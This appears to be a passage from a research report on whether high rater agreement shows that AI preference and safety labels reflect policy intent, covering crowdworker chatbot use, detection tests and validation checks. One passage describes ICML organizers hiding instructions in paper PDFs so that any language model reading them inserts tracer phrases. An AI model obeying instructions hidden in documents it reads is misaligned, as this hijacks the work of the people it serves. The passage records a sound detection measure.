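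Workers messaged ChatGPT during 1.76% of these submissions. Some messages had nothing to do with the study, so the researchers used another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to judge whether ChatGPT had supplied content for an answer. By this count, workers used ChatGPT's help on 7,100 submissions, or 1.00%. The model's judgment matched a human annotator's on 88 of 100 test cases (kappa 0.76). Its mistakes can't change the result much, because the rate would be only 1.76% even if workers had sent every message to get help with the study.

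About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they had made about 1,750 submissions each, and only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of them. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without them, the overall rate would have been 0.40%. The researchers found no increase in its use over the three years.

About 53% of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the formats that raters use for preference pairs and safety labels, though some also involved free text. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended answers, so it would miss AI help with these formats. Workers also had little risk of losing pay. The people running the studies approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of other submissions. They approved all 60 assisted submissions in which the worker's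 ChatGPT conversation showed that the study prohibited AI.

The 1% has several limits:

- **One platform.** Prolific is among the better platforms for data quality, and the drone survey suggests that Mechanical Turk is very different.
- **One chatbot.** About 76% of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers had no histories from those services. Conversations that workers had deleted would probably be missing too.
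- **Volunteers.** Of 2,884 people who qualified for the earlier study, 767 donated a ChatGPT history, and 425 of those later shared their Prolific records. People who had broken a study's rules may have been less willing to take part.

These limits mean the true rate could be higher. But the group included only regular ChatGPT users, so its rate is probably higher than that of Prolific workers in general. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had used AI on a study at least once. An indirect method, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true, gave an estimate of 14%.

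### Why a third and one percent can both be right

The 2023 studies looked at a single task, chosen because a chatbot could do it easily, while Sehgal and colleagues covered more than 127,000 studies of every kind. A low overall rate across many studies can include a high rate in a few. For example, if workers used a chatbot for 30% of submissions in one study and 0.4% in 49 others of the same size, the overall rate would be about 1%.

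The platform explains only part of the difference between results, since the second summarization study also used Prolific. The method of counting may matter too. For the version of the task without requests or obstacles, the classifier's estimate was 27.6%, while 15.8% of workers admitted using ChatGPT and the strict checks caught 10.9%. But even the lowest of these figures is about ten times the average that Sehgal and colleagues found, so the task probably explains much of the difference.

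In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) asked 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers whether they had noticed LLM use, and 44 had. This figure counts researchers who noticed it at least once, so it doesn't measure what share of answers was affected. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data without marking them or treating them differently.

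The most common warning signs were a machine-like style and unusually fast work, each named by 28 of the 44. Speed may be a poor guide, because flagged participants in the drone survey took longer than the others (a median of ten minutes compared with six), although this difference could be due to chance.

A developer therefore can't assume that either 1% or 33% applies to its own labels. Raters might rarely use a language model for a short safety question on Prolific, but use one much more often for a task that requires long written explanations.

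### How assistance can raise agreement

Suppose two raters each label the same preference pairs. Two unaided raters agree 70% of the time, and so do an unaided rater and one who copies a model. Two raters who both copy a model agree 95% of the time. If s is the share of assisted labels, and the two raters decide independently when to use the model, both labels on a pair come from the model with probability s². Then:

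agreement = 0.70 × (1 − s²) + 0.95 × s² = 0.70 + 0.25 × s²

The table applies this formula to several of the rates above. Most of these rates come from surveys and summaries, so they only illustrate what could happen in a labeling project.

| Share of assisted labels | Where researchers found a similar rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 70.0% |
| 1% | Prolific, all kinds of studies | 70.0% |
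| 8% | Prolific, drone survey | 70.2% |
| 33% | Mechanical Turk, summaries (lower estimate) | 72.7% |
| 60% | | 79.0% |
| 84% | Mechanical Turk, drone survey | 87.6% |

Because the share is squared, assistance has little effect on agreement until it is common. Agreement rises by less than a hundredth of a percentage point at a 1% share, but by nine points at 60%. With that nine-point rise, the accuracy formula would wrongly show accuracy improving from 82% to 88%, even if the model were no more accurate than the raters.

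The 95% figure is realistic only if raters use the same model or very similar ones. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that one model was highly consistent across different prompts, much as Gemma was in the restaurant study, but agreement between different models was only 62.9%. If 60% of labels were assisted and raters used several chatbots that agreed 80% of the time, overall agreement would be about 74% instead of 79%.

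Assistance can also lower agreement. If the model agrees with unaided raters only 60% of the time, agreement falls from 70% to 68% when 30% of labels are assisted, but rises to 74% when 60% are. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) found that adding labels from Google's PaLM 2 to human labels raised agreement, while adding labels from GPT-3, which agreed less with people, lowered it. Both models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones. A normal agreement figure therefore can't rule out assistance.

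The formula also assumes that raters don't use the model on the same items. If they all use it for the same difficult 10% of pairs, agreement rises by 2.5 points, compared with 0.25 points if each uses it on a random 10%. Some selective use seems likely, because 40% of the assisted submissions on Prolific contained only one exchange with ChatGPT, but whether different raters choose the same items is unknown.

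If the 1% figure also applies to labeling, raters' use of language models can explain very little of the agreement in Prolific datasets such as MultiPref. ChatGPT use can't explain the agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic reported between 2019 and 2022, because those labels were collected before ChatGPT was released.

### Assisted preference and safety labels

No one appears to have published a measurement of how often raters use a language model for preference pairs or safety labels. Sehgal and colleagues came close with a classifier that had a category for rating and comparing material, but their published results combine that category with personal facts and attitudes. Together these made up 55% of the assisted submissions. The paper doesn't report how many labeling tasks the workers did, so readers can't calculate a rate for labeling alone.

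*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers marked the themes in quotations from community discussions. Some of them were openly shown labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, and they followed the suggestions so often that the majority labels shifted toward the model's. Using these majority labels as gold labels raised the models' measured performance. This would be a particular problem for a benchmark, because a model would get credit for matching labels that a model had suggested.

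The suggestions made workers more confident but no faster. Workers spent 66 to 79 seconds on a quotation with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 seconds without, although an extra question about the suggestions may account for the difference. They still had to read the quotations. A rater who secretly copies a model's choice may not read the item, so their labels would probably be even closer to the model's.

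A choice copied from a language model is hard to detect because a click has no writing style. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a test that requires no gold labels. The researchers have a language model label the same items and group them by its answer. Within each group, they check whether a rater's label matches other raters' labels for the same item more often than their labels for a different item.

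For example, suppose people choose answer A on 70% of the pairs where the model prefers A. A rater who copies the model always chooses A, and so matches another person 70% of the time whether their labels are for the same pair or different pairs. This rater scores zero. A rater who reads the answers and also chooses A 70% of the time might match another person 75% of the time on the same pair, but would match only 58% of the time on different pairs (0.7² + 0.3²). This rater scores 0.17 (0.75 − 0.58), because the labels reflect something that other people noticed and the model missed.

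The researchers tried the test on hate-speech and toxicity labels and on a preference dataset that appears to be MultiPref. Since nobody knows which real raters used a model, they replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, and others chose at random or nearly always gave the most common answer.

On the preference data, a randomly chosen real rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater about 85% of the time. For four other methods, the figure was 65% to 70%. The simplest, which counts how often a rater agrees with others, averaged 65% but fell to 40% or less in the worst tenth of the trials, where cheaters tended to look more reliable than real raters. A developer that keeps only the raters with the highest agreement could therefore favor people who copy a model.

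The new test is too inaccurate to be the sole basis for dismissing a rater, since some real raters scored lower than the average cheater. It works best when the researchers use the same model as the cheaters, and it could miss a rater who combines their own judgment with the model's answer. It also depends on people agreeing with each other in ways that the model doesn't predict. Zhang, Pang and colleagues found such agreement with GPT-4 and other models that are now old, but there may be less of it with newer models.

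### Contractors and experts

Reports about data vendors show that some of their raters use language models, but give no rate. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) found that vendors had dismissed several contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. One contractor said that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor, which calls its contractors experts. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

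The contractors who review other raters' work are told not to use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work, and they must not tell the rater what made them suspicious. Apart from speed, these signs appear only in written comments, so a rater who writes their own comments but copies a model's choice would be hard to catch.

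Cox also spoke to a contractor who sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Ordinary quality checks have some chance of catching this because it lowers agreement, but copying a good model's answers may raise agreement and pass the same checks.

An older case comes from Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" program, which was supposed to employ experts and helped train Google's AI systems. Futurism, drawing on internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, reports that between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded the program with gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes", and that many still got paid. It is doubtful that these contributors were experts, so the case may be better evidence of poor screening than of how professionals behave.

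The closest measurement of language model use by domain professionals comes from peer review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes a check at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The organizers hid instructions in each paper's PDF for any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person was extremely unlikely to use both by accident.

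The organizers caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model but submitted a total of 795 reviews that broke this agreement, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. The true rate of violations must be higher. The 1% is a share of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed some use of a language model, and the check caught only reviewers who gave a model the PDF and kept the phrases in its output. The check was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period. The similarity to the 1% on Prolific is a coincidence, because the conference figure is a minimum for a single long writing task and the Prolific figure is an average over many kinds of studies.

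Experts can also be swayed by a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators assigned topics to transcripts. Their labels matched a language model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. The suggestions may have helped the experts find topics they had missed, but the researchers concluded that the suggestions had biased the experts' judgment.

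No published study appears to have measured the rate at which expert raters, whether professionals or trained annotators, secretly use language models to label. Their work often has the features that encouraged such use in 2023, since it can take a long time, as the comparisons in GDPval did, and raters can often paste the material into a chatbot. But experts may have more to lose if a vendor catches them, so their rate could be higher or lower than that of crowdworkers. A vendor could ask a sample of its experts to donate their chatbot histories, the method Sehgal and colleagues used, but those who had broken their contracts would have good reason to refuse.

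## Whether higher agreement means the policy was captured

High agreement often means that raters share an understanding of the policy, but agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to what the policy's writers meant. Labeling teams often treat high agreement as a sign that raters have understood the policy. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gives the usual reasoning, which is that people who keep choosing the same labels probably share an understanding of the guidelines and so will apply them consistently.

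### The case for agreement

The main practical advantage of measuring agreement is that it requires no gold labels. As Harvey and colleagues point out, a team that already had the right label for every item wouldn't need raters. To measure agreement, a team only needs a second rater to label some of the items. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes a common way to save money, in which each rater labels a separate part of the data once the raters agree well enough on a shared sample.

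Low agreement also limits how accurate raters can be, even if their errors aren't independent. When two raters give different labels to an item with two options, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy on such items is 50%. On the items where they agree, it is at most 100%. So across all items:

highest possible average accuracy = (1 + agreement) / 2

High agreement between two raters makes high accuracy possible but doesn't guarantee it. If they agree on 70% of items, their average accuracy can't be higher than 85% or lower than (1 − agreement) / 2, which is 15%. If they agree on 90%, the maximum rises to 95% but the minimum falls to 5%.

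A drop in agreement can also show a team where to look for a problem. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators had 62% exact agreement on whether texts were stigmatizing. In the next round, a new annotator joined two of them, and agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer marked 66.7% of the texts as stigmatizing, while the other two marked 30.0% and 24.7%. These rates show that the newcomer applied a different threshold, but they don't show whose threshold was right. The team discussed the disagreements and revised its guidelines.

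A label can't represent a policy if it depends on who happens to read the text, because it then records the choice of rater as much as the rule. The final label should therefore be reliable, but individual raters needn't agree closely, because a vote can cancel their random errors. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, conclude that standard agreement measures are "neither necessary nor sufficient" to ensure high-quality labels.

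### Labels as measurements

Harvey and colleagues argue against relying on agreement, drawing on a review of 132 publications and their ten interviews. They treat labeling as measurement with four stages. A team defines a concept, turns the definition into guidelines and answer options, applies these to the items, and then checks the results for reliability and validity. Agreement between raters is one reliability check in the last stage. A fault in the definition or the guidelines affects every rater, so comparing raters with one another may not reveal it.

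The paper lists five sources of bad labels. For each, the table gives an example from safety labeling, the suggested remedies, and a case where agreement would stay high despite the problem.

| Source | Example | Remedy | When agreement stays high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: the rater doesn't follow the instructions | Judging the user's request instead of the answer | Retrain or remove the rater, or give feedback | Most raters make the same mistake |
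| Ambiguity: the instructions don't settle the label | A ban on offensive language doesn't mention quotations | Improve the instructions or categories | Everyone reads the rule in the same unintended way |
| Impossibility: the item lacks the necessary information | The user doesn't say who owns the building | Add context or remove the item | Everyone chooses "unsafe" when in doubt |
| Subjectivity: the label depends on values or beliefs | Deciding whether a religious joke is harmful | Improve the instructions or categories | The raters share the same values |
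| Identity: the wrong kind of rater gave the label | A chatbot chooses in place of a person | Remove those raters | Several raters copy the same chatbot |

Harvey and colleagues suggest letting raters say that an item can't be labeled. This separates items where the rules are ambiguous from items that better instructions wouldn't help raters label. They also cite research on managers who treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay the raters, even though widespread disagreement more likely meant that the task was unclear.

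The study is better evidence about how teams work than about how often labels with high agreement are wrong. Seven of the ten interviewees had calculated agreement, and four said that high agreement doesn't necessarily mean correct labels. But all ten were researchers based in North America, and Harvey and colleagues didn't relabel any data to check for errors.

### Two pools of raters

Annotators can agree closely with each other and still often label items differently from what a policy's writers intended. Suppose a policy forbids offensive language, but its writers want to allow quotations of it in lessons. The guidelines don't make this clear, and such quotations make up a fifth of the items.

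Every rater in pool A thinks that quotations break the policy. They apply this reading with random slips on 5% of items. The raters in pool B understand the exception for quotations, but they are less careful and make random slips on 15% of items.

Two raters from pool A agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items. Each matches policy intent on 95% of the clear items but only 5% of the quotations, where a rater matches it only by slipping. Overall, each matches intent on 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of items. Raters from pool B agree less often, on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of items, but each matches intent more often, on 85%.

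| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 90.5% | 74.5% |
| Accuracy that the formula infers from agreement | 95% | 85% |
| One rater's match with policy intent | 77% | 85% |
| Match of a majority of three | 80% | 94% |

A majority vote widens the gap between the pools. Pool B's raters make mistakes on different items, so a vote removes most of them. A vote also removes pool A's slips, but it keeps the misreading its raters share, so adding raters can't raise pool A's match with the policy above 80%.

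Which pool matches policy intent more often depends on how common the unclear items are. If quotations made up 11% of the items, single raters from the two pools would match it equally often. With a majority vote of three raters, the pools would be equal at about 5%. A developer whose guidelines have few gaps would therefore do better with the careful raters in pool A.

The two kinds of error also affect a trained model differently. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 items with known labels, then corrupted them. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000 items, against both the corrupted and the true labels. When the errors were random, the network scored higher on the true labels, because the errors contained no pattern for it to learn.

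When the simulated rater overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its score on the corrupted labels could be misleadingly high. This could happen even with a kappa above 0.8 if the items contained only weak clues to the correct label. The simulated raters overused a label independently of each other, so heavy overuse lowered their kappa. Pool A's problem would be harder to notice because its raters all go wrong on the same items.

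### How agreement can rise without better labels

Careful raters can still share a misreading. For instance, some DICES raters judged the whole conversation instead of the chatbot's last reply, and a group of raters who all did this could have agreed very well with each other.

Agreement can also rise because a team replaces a difficult concept with a crude rule. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells a story from a 1999 article about UCLA researchers who sorted television shows by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting high agreement and ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The paper gives no agreement figures, so the story is only an illustration. A safety team could make the same mistake by telling raters to mark every text that mentions a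 weapon as unsafe. The rule would be easy to apply, but raters would have to flag a museum's description of a sword.

Changing what counts as one item can have a similar effect. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had labeled gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. The interviewee's team labeled longer passages instead of single sentences because this would increase agreement. A remark made three times in a passage then counted only once, although the interviewee believed that repetition influences listeners.

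Some teams drop the items on which raters disagree, assuming those items are too hard. In the two-pool example, suppose a developer asks two raters about each item and keeps only the items on which they agree. Agreement on the remaining items is 100% in both pools. The share of labels that match the policy's intent rises from 85% to 97% in pool B, but only from 77% to 80% in pool A. Dropping disputed items removes most random slips but leaves the shared misreading in place. In real data, it also tends to remove borderline cases, which a developer may need most when testing a safety classifier.

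A team can also raise agreement by choosing raters who think alike. The stigma researchers could probably have restored their earlier agreement by dismissing the newcomer, whether or not the newcomer had read the texts correctly. Screening raters by their agreement with task authors is safer, but only if the authors' labels reflect the policy.

### How better understanding raises agreement

Clearer rules are the most obvious way to raise both agreement and fidelity to the policy. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines raised agreement on hate speech from about 73% to 93.7%. The experiment used only posts that had split earlier raters two to one, so the guidelines raised agreement on cases that had been hard.

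The raters who had the detailed guidelines must have departed from the earlier majority vote in at least a third of their answers, because that vote had called half of the posts hateful and the less common label made up only an estimated 17% of the new answers. The earlier raters had received only a brief definition and an explanatory paragraph, so the new labels may well be closer to what Röttger and colleagues meant, but they didn't label the posts themselves for comparison.

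Worked cases can help where a general rule is hard to write. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) proposes a procedure in which people or language models base new decisions on a group's past decisions, much as judges use precedents. The researchers tried both binding and non-binding precedents. Binding precedents should make decisions more alike, but they bring decisions closer to the policy's intent only if the people who decided the earlier cases understood the policy.

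Contact with task authors can correct mistakes that raters share. For *PAM* (2025), nine experienced annotators rated how well model answers complied with written policies. In a pilot, they tended to confuse compliance with general answer quality, and they marked answers down for faults in the user's prompt. The researchers clarified the task through a messaging channel. Raters could easily have agreed while making these mistakes, since a well-written answer that breaks the policy can look good to all of them. The researchers could recognize the mistakes because they knew what the ratings were for.

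A high agreement figure doesn't show which of these processes produced it. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) sorted 6,501 items from Anthropic's preference data by the human value they expressed. Five researchers held several rounds of discussion and practice labeling, then independently labeled the same 200 items. Their alpha was 0.85, above Krippendorff's stricter threshold. The paper concludes that several people can apply the categories consistently once they understand them.

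That conclusion is reasonable, but it concerns reliability. The discussions may have helped everyone understand the categories, or the group may have adopted conventions that an outsider wouldn't guess from the written definitions. For example, a question about Roman history could fit either of two categories, seeking information for a specific use or seeking knowledge for personal enlightenment. These two categories covered 68% of the items, so a convention for choosing between them could change the study's main result without lowering alpha.

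Obi and colleagues could have asked someone who had missed their discussions to label the data using the written categories. Much lower agreement with the group would have meant that the group relied on something that wasn't written down. Blind labels from an ethics specialist would have tested whether the categories captured the intended values. The researchers treated their own labels as correct when they trained a classifier, so its accuracy of about 80% isn't evidence on either question.

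### Whether to keep disagreement

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as a defect. If a project aims to record raters' own beliefs, which Röttger and colleagues call descriptive labeling, a majority vote discards information the project was meant to collect. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends preserving legitimate differences, for example by training models to predict individual raters' judgments.

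Kraus and Kroll say that whether to treat disagreement as error depends on the task. Counting the words in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is an error. Image classification usually has a right answer, but some pictures are ambiguous. Judging whether language is sexist draws on a person's experience and beliefs. For such judgments, they would keep the disagreement and make sure the raters represent the people who will use the system.

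Kraus and Kroll's own case study shows that these precautions aren't enough. A company had to choose between two filters that stop a chatbot from answering controversial questions. Out of 7,795 questions, one filter flagged 87 and the other 1,052. Kraus and Kroll showed Prolific workers resembling the chatbot's users 50 questions that only the stricter filter had flagged. Agreement among the 80 workers whose answers they kept was low, with an alpha of 0.21, but most answers leaned toward "yes", and Kraus and Kroll concluded that the stricter filter was closer to users' preferences.

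However, the researchers had asked the workers whether each question called for an opinion or a value judgment, not whether the chatbot should refuse to answer it. A user may think that a question about religion is a matter of opinion and still want an answer. The researchers had kept the workers' disagreement and chosen a suitable group, but they didn't measure the preference they needed.

The argument for keeping disagreement is weaker for safety labels, because a developer's policy has authors and the developer can ask them what they meant. A rater may sincerely believe that quoting an insult in a lesson is harmful, but if the authors decided to allow such quotations, "unsafe" is still the wrong label under that policy. Röttger and colleagues add that detailed guidelines make the chosen belief visible, so other people can challenge it.

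This reply settles which label follows the policy, but not whether the policy is good. If many raters object to the exception for quotations, the policy's authors may want to reconsider it. To help them decide, a developer can store every rater's label and reasons, while training its classifier on the label the authors intended.

### When the authors haven't decided

The reply fails if the authors have no settled view. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine software developers who wrote criteria for the output of a model that extracted entity names from tweets, and who graded examples. They needed criteria to grade the examples, but didn't know what their criteria were until they had graded some. As they graded, five of the nine wanted to add criteria or reinterpreted existing ones, which the paper calls criteria drift.

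Two developers first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more output, they wanted to require this only of most entities. Developers could also mean different things by the same rule. Two had a criterion against hashtags in the output, but for a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out and the other wanted it to extract the name without the symbol.

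Trying to be consistent could make the grades less valid. One developer twice marked an output as bad to match earlier grades, without believing it was bad. Doing so would have improved the developer's score on a reliability check.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that domain experts and lay users also changed their criteria after seeing a model's output. The paper raises the question of whether they were refining their standards or reacting to the particular examples they saw. If they were reacting, a policy writer who saw different examples first might settle on a different rule. Participants in these studies wrote criteria for a short exercise, and people who write a company's safety policy have probably thought about it for longer. But users keep making new kinds of requests, so even careful policy writers will meet cases they never considered.

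Until the policy's authors have decided a question, there is no policy intent for a label to match. Disagreement among raters can be the first sign that the authors need to decide, and that sign is missing when raters are unanimous, as in pool A. If the authors still disagree with one another after careful thought, someone needs the authority to choose.

### Checks against policy intent

The most direct check is to have the policy's writers label some items without seeing the raters' answers, and then compare the two sets of labels. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes this procedure with a language model in place of the raters. Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. The experts study the mismatches, ask the model for its reasons, and clarify the policy where its wording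 caused the confusion. They repeat this until they are satisfied. A developer should also have two of the policy's writers label the items separately, before discussing any, to find out whether they agree with each other.

The choice of items matters more than their number. In a random sample of 100 items, pool A would match the authors about 77 times and pool B about 85 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a sample of only 20 items, all quotations, pool A would match about once and pool B about 17 times. It is hard to know in advance which clause raters might misread, so the authors should include a few items for every exception in the policy.

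Paired items test whether raters notice the fact a rule depends on. For the invented policy against helping people enter a building without the owner's permission, a user in one item asks how to open a neighbor's garage door because the neighbor has asked them to fetch a ladder. In the other, the user asks the same question but wants to fetch the ladder without the neighbor knowing. A rater who marks every such request as unsafe gets half the items right but never both in a pair.

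*CoPE* (2025) applies contradictory policies to the same text. A model can succeed only by following each policy, because a general notion of what is offensive would produce the same label under both. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a similarly strict test, which gives a model several policies at once and counts its labels for a text as correct only if they match the gold labels under every policy. Both tests are for models, but a developer could give them to raters too.

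However, the *CoPE* team's method for producing gold labels has a weakness. The team labeled the same texts under two versions of a policy and reviewed only the texts whose labels differed. It revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. If both versions led to the same unintended label for a text, the team would not have reviewed that text.

Having raters label the same items again can reveal random slips, but it doesn't test whether their labels match what the policy intended. Pool A's raters would repeat their own labels 90.5% of the time and pool B's only 74.5%, so this check also gives the wrong pool the higher score. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 200 difficult items twice, two weeks apart. The tasks included identifying offensive language and judging whether one sentence follows from another.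 On average, the crowdworkers matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and each other's labels 66.7% of the time.

Harvey and colleagues recommend repeat ratings to distinguish ambiguity from subjectivity, reasoning that people contradict themselves more often on ambiguous items. Abercrombie and colleagues tested this by having two trained researchers classify items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The classifications didn't explain the patterns of agreement, and the two researchers often disagreed about them, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. The test was small, but it doesn't support this use of repeat ratings.

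Written reasons can reveal a misreading even when the labels agree. For *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), three annotators with security experience decided whether a policy allowed or prohibited a request in each of 200 situations. They were unanimous on 186, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.91. Discussion of the other 14 overturned the majority label in three cases, so a majority vote was unreliable where the annotators disagreed.

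The annotators also wrote notes on how they had interpreted 67 situations, and all three must have agreed on at least 53 of them. Policy writers could read such notes and find a wrong assumption that all three shared. The researchers then turned the labels into formal rules, and two separately written programs reproduced 198 of the 200 labels. The other two labels depended on a lenient reading of who had issued an approval. Because the rules came from the annotators' own labels, they tested the labels' consistency, but they also exposed an assumption that the policy writers could confirm or reject.

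Developers can't apply these checks to data that has no clear policy. Oesterling and colleagues note that the popular safety datasets BeaverTails and WildGuardMix provide safe and unsafe labels without detailed guidelines.

No published study appears to have used these checks to compare two pools of raters and also reported the agreement within each pool. *BabelSafe* (2026) reports one of the necessary figures. Ten Prolific workers labeled each item in a multilingual safety test, and their answers matched the test's gold labels 81.6% of the time on average. But language models produced the gold labels by applying rules drawn from regulations, so the figure doesn't show how often workers matched the people who wrote the rules.

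In 2023, OpenAI compared GPT-4 with two groups of human moderators, one well trained and one lightly trained. According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, the well-trained moderators outperformed GPT-4 in every area tested, though often by a small margin, while the lightly trained ones did about as well as the model. This suggests that training improves moderation decisions. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include agreement rates within each group, so it's unclear whether the better group also agreed more.
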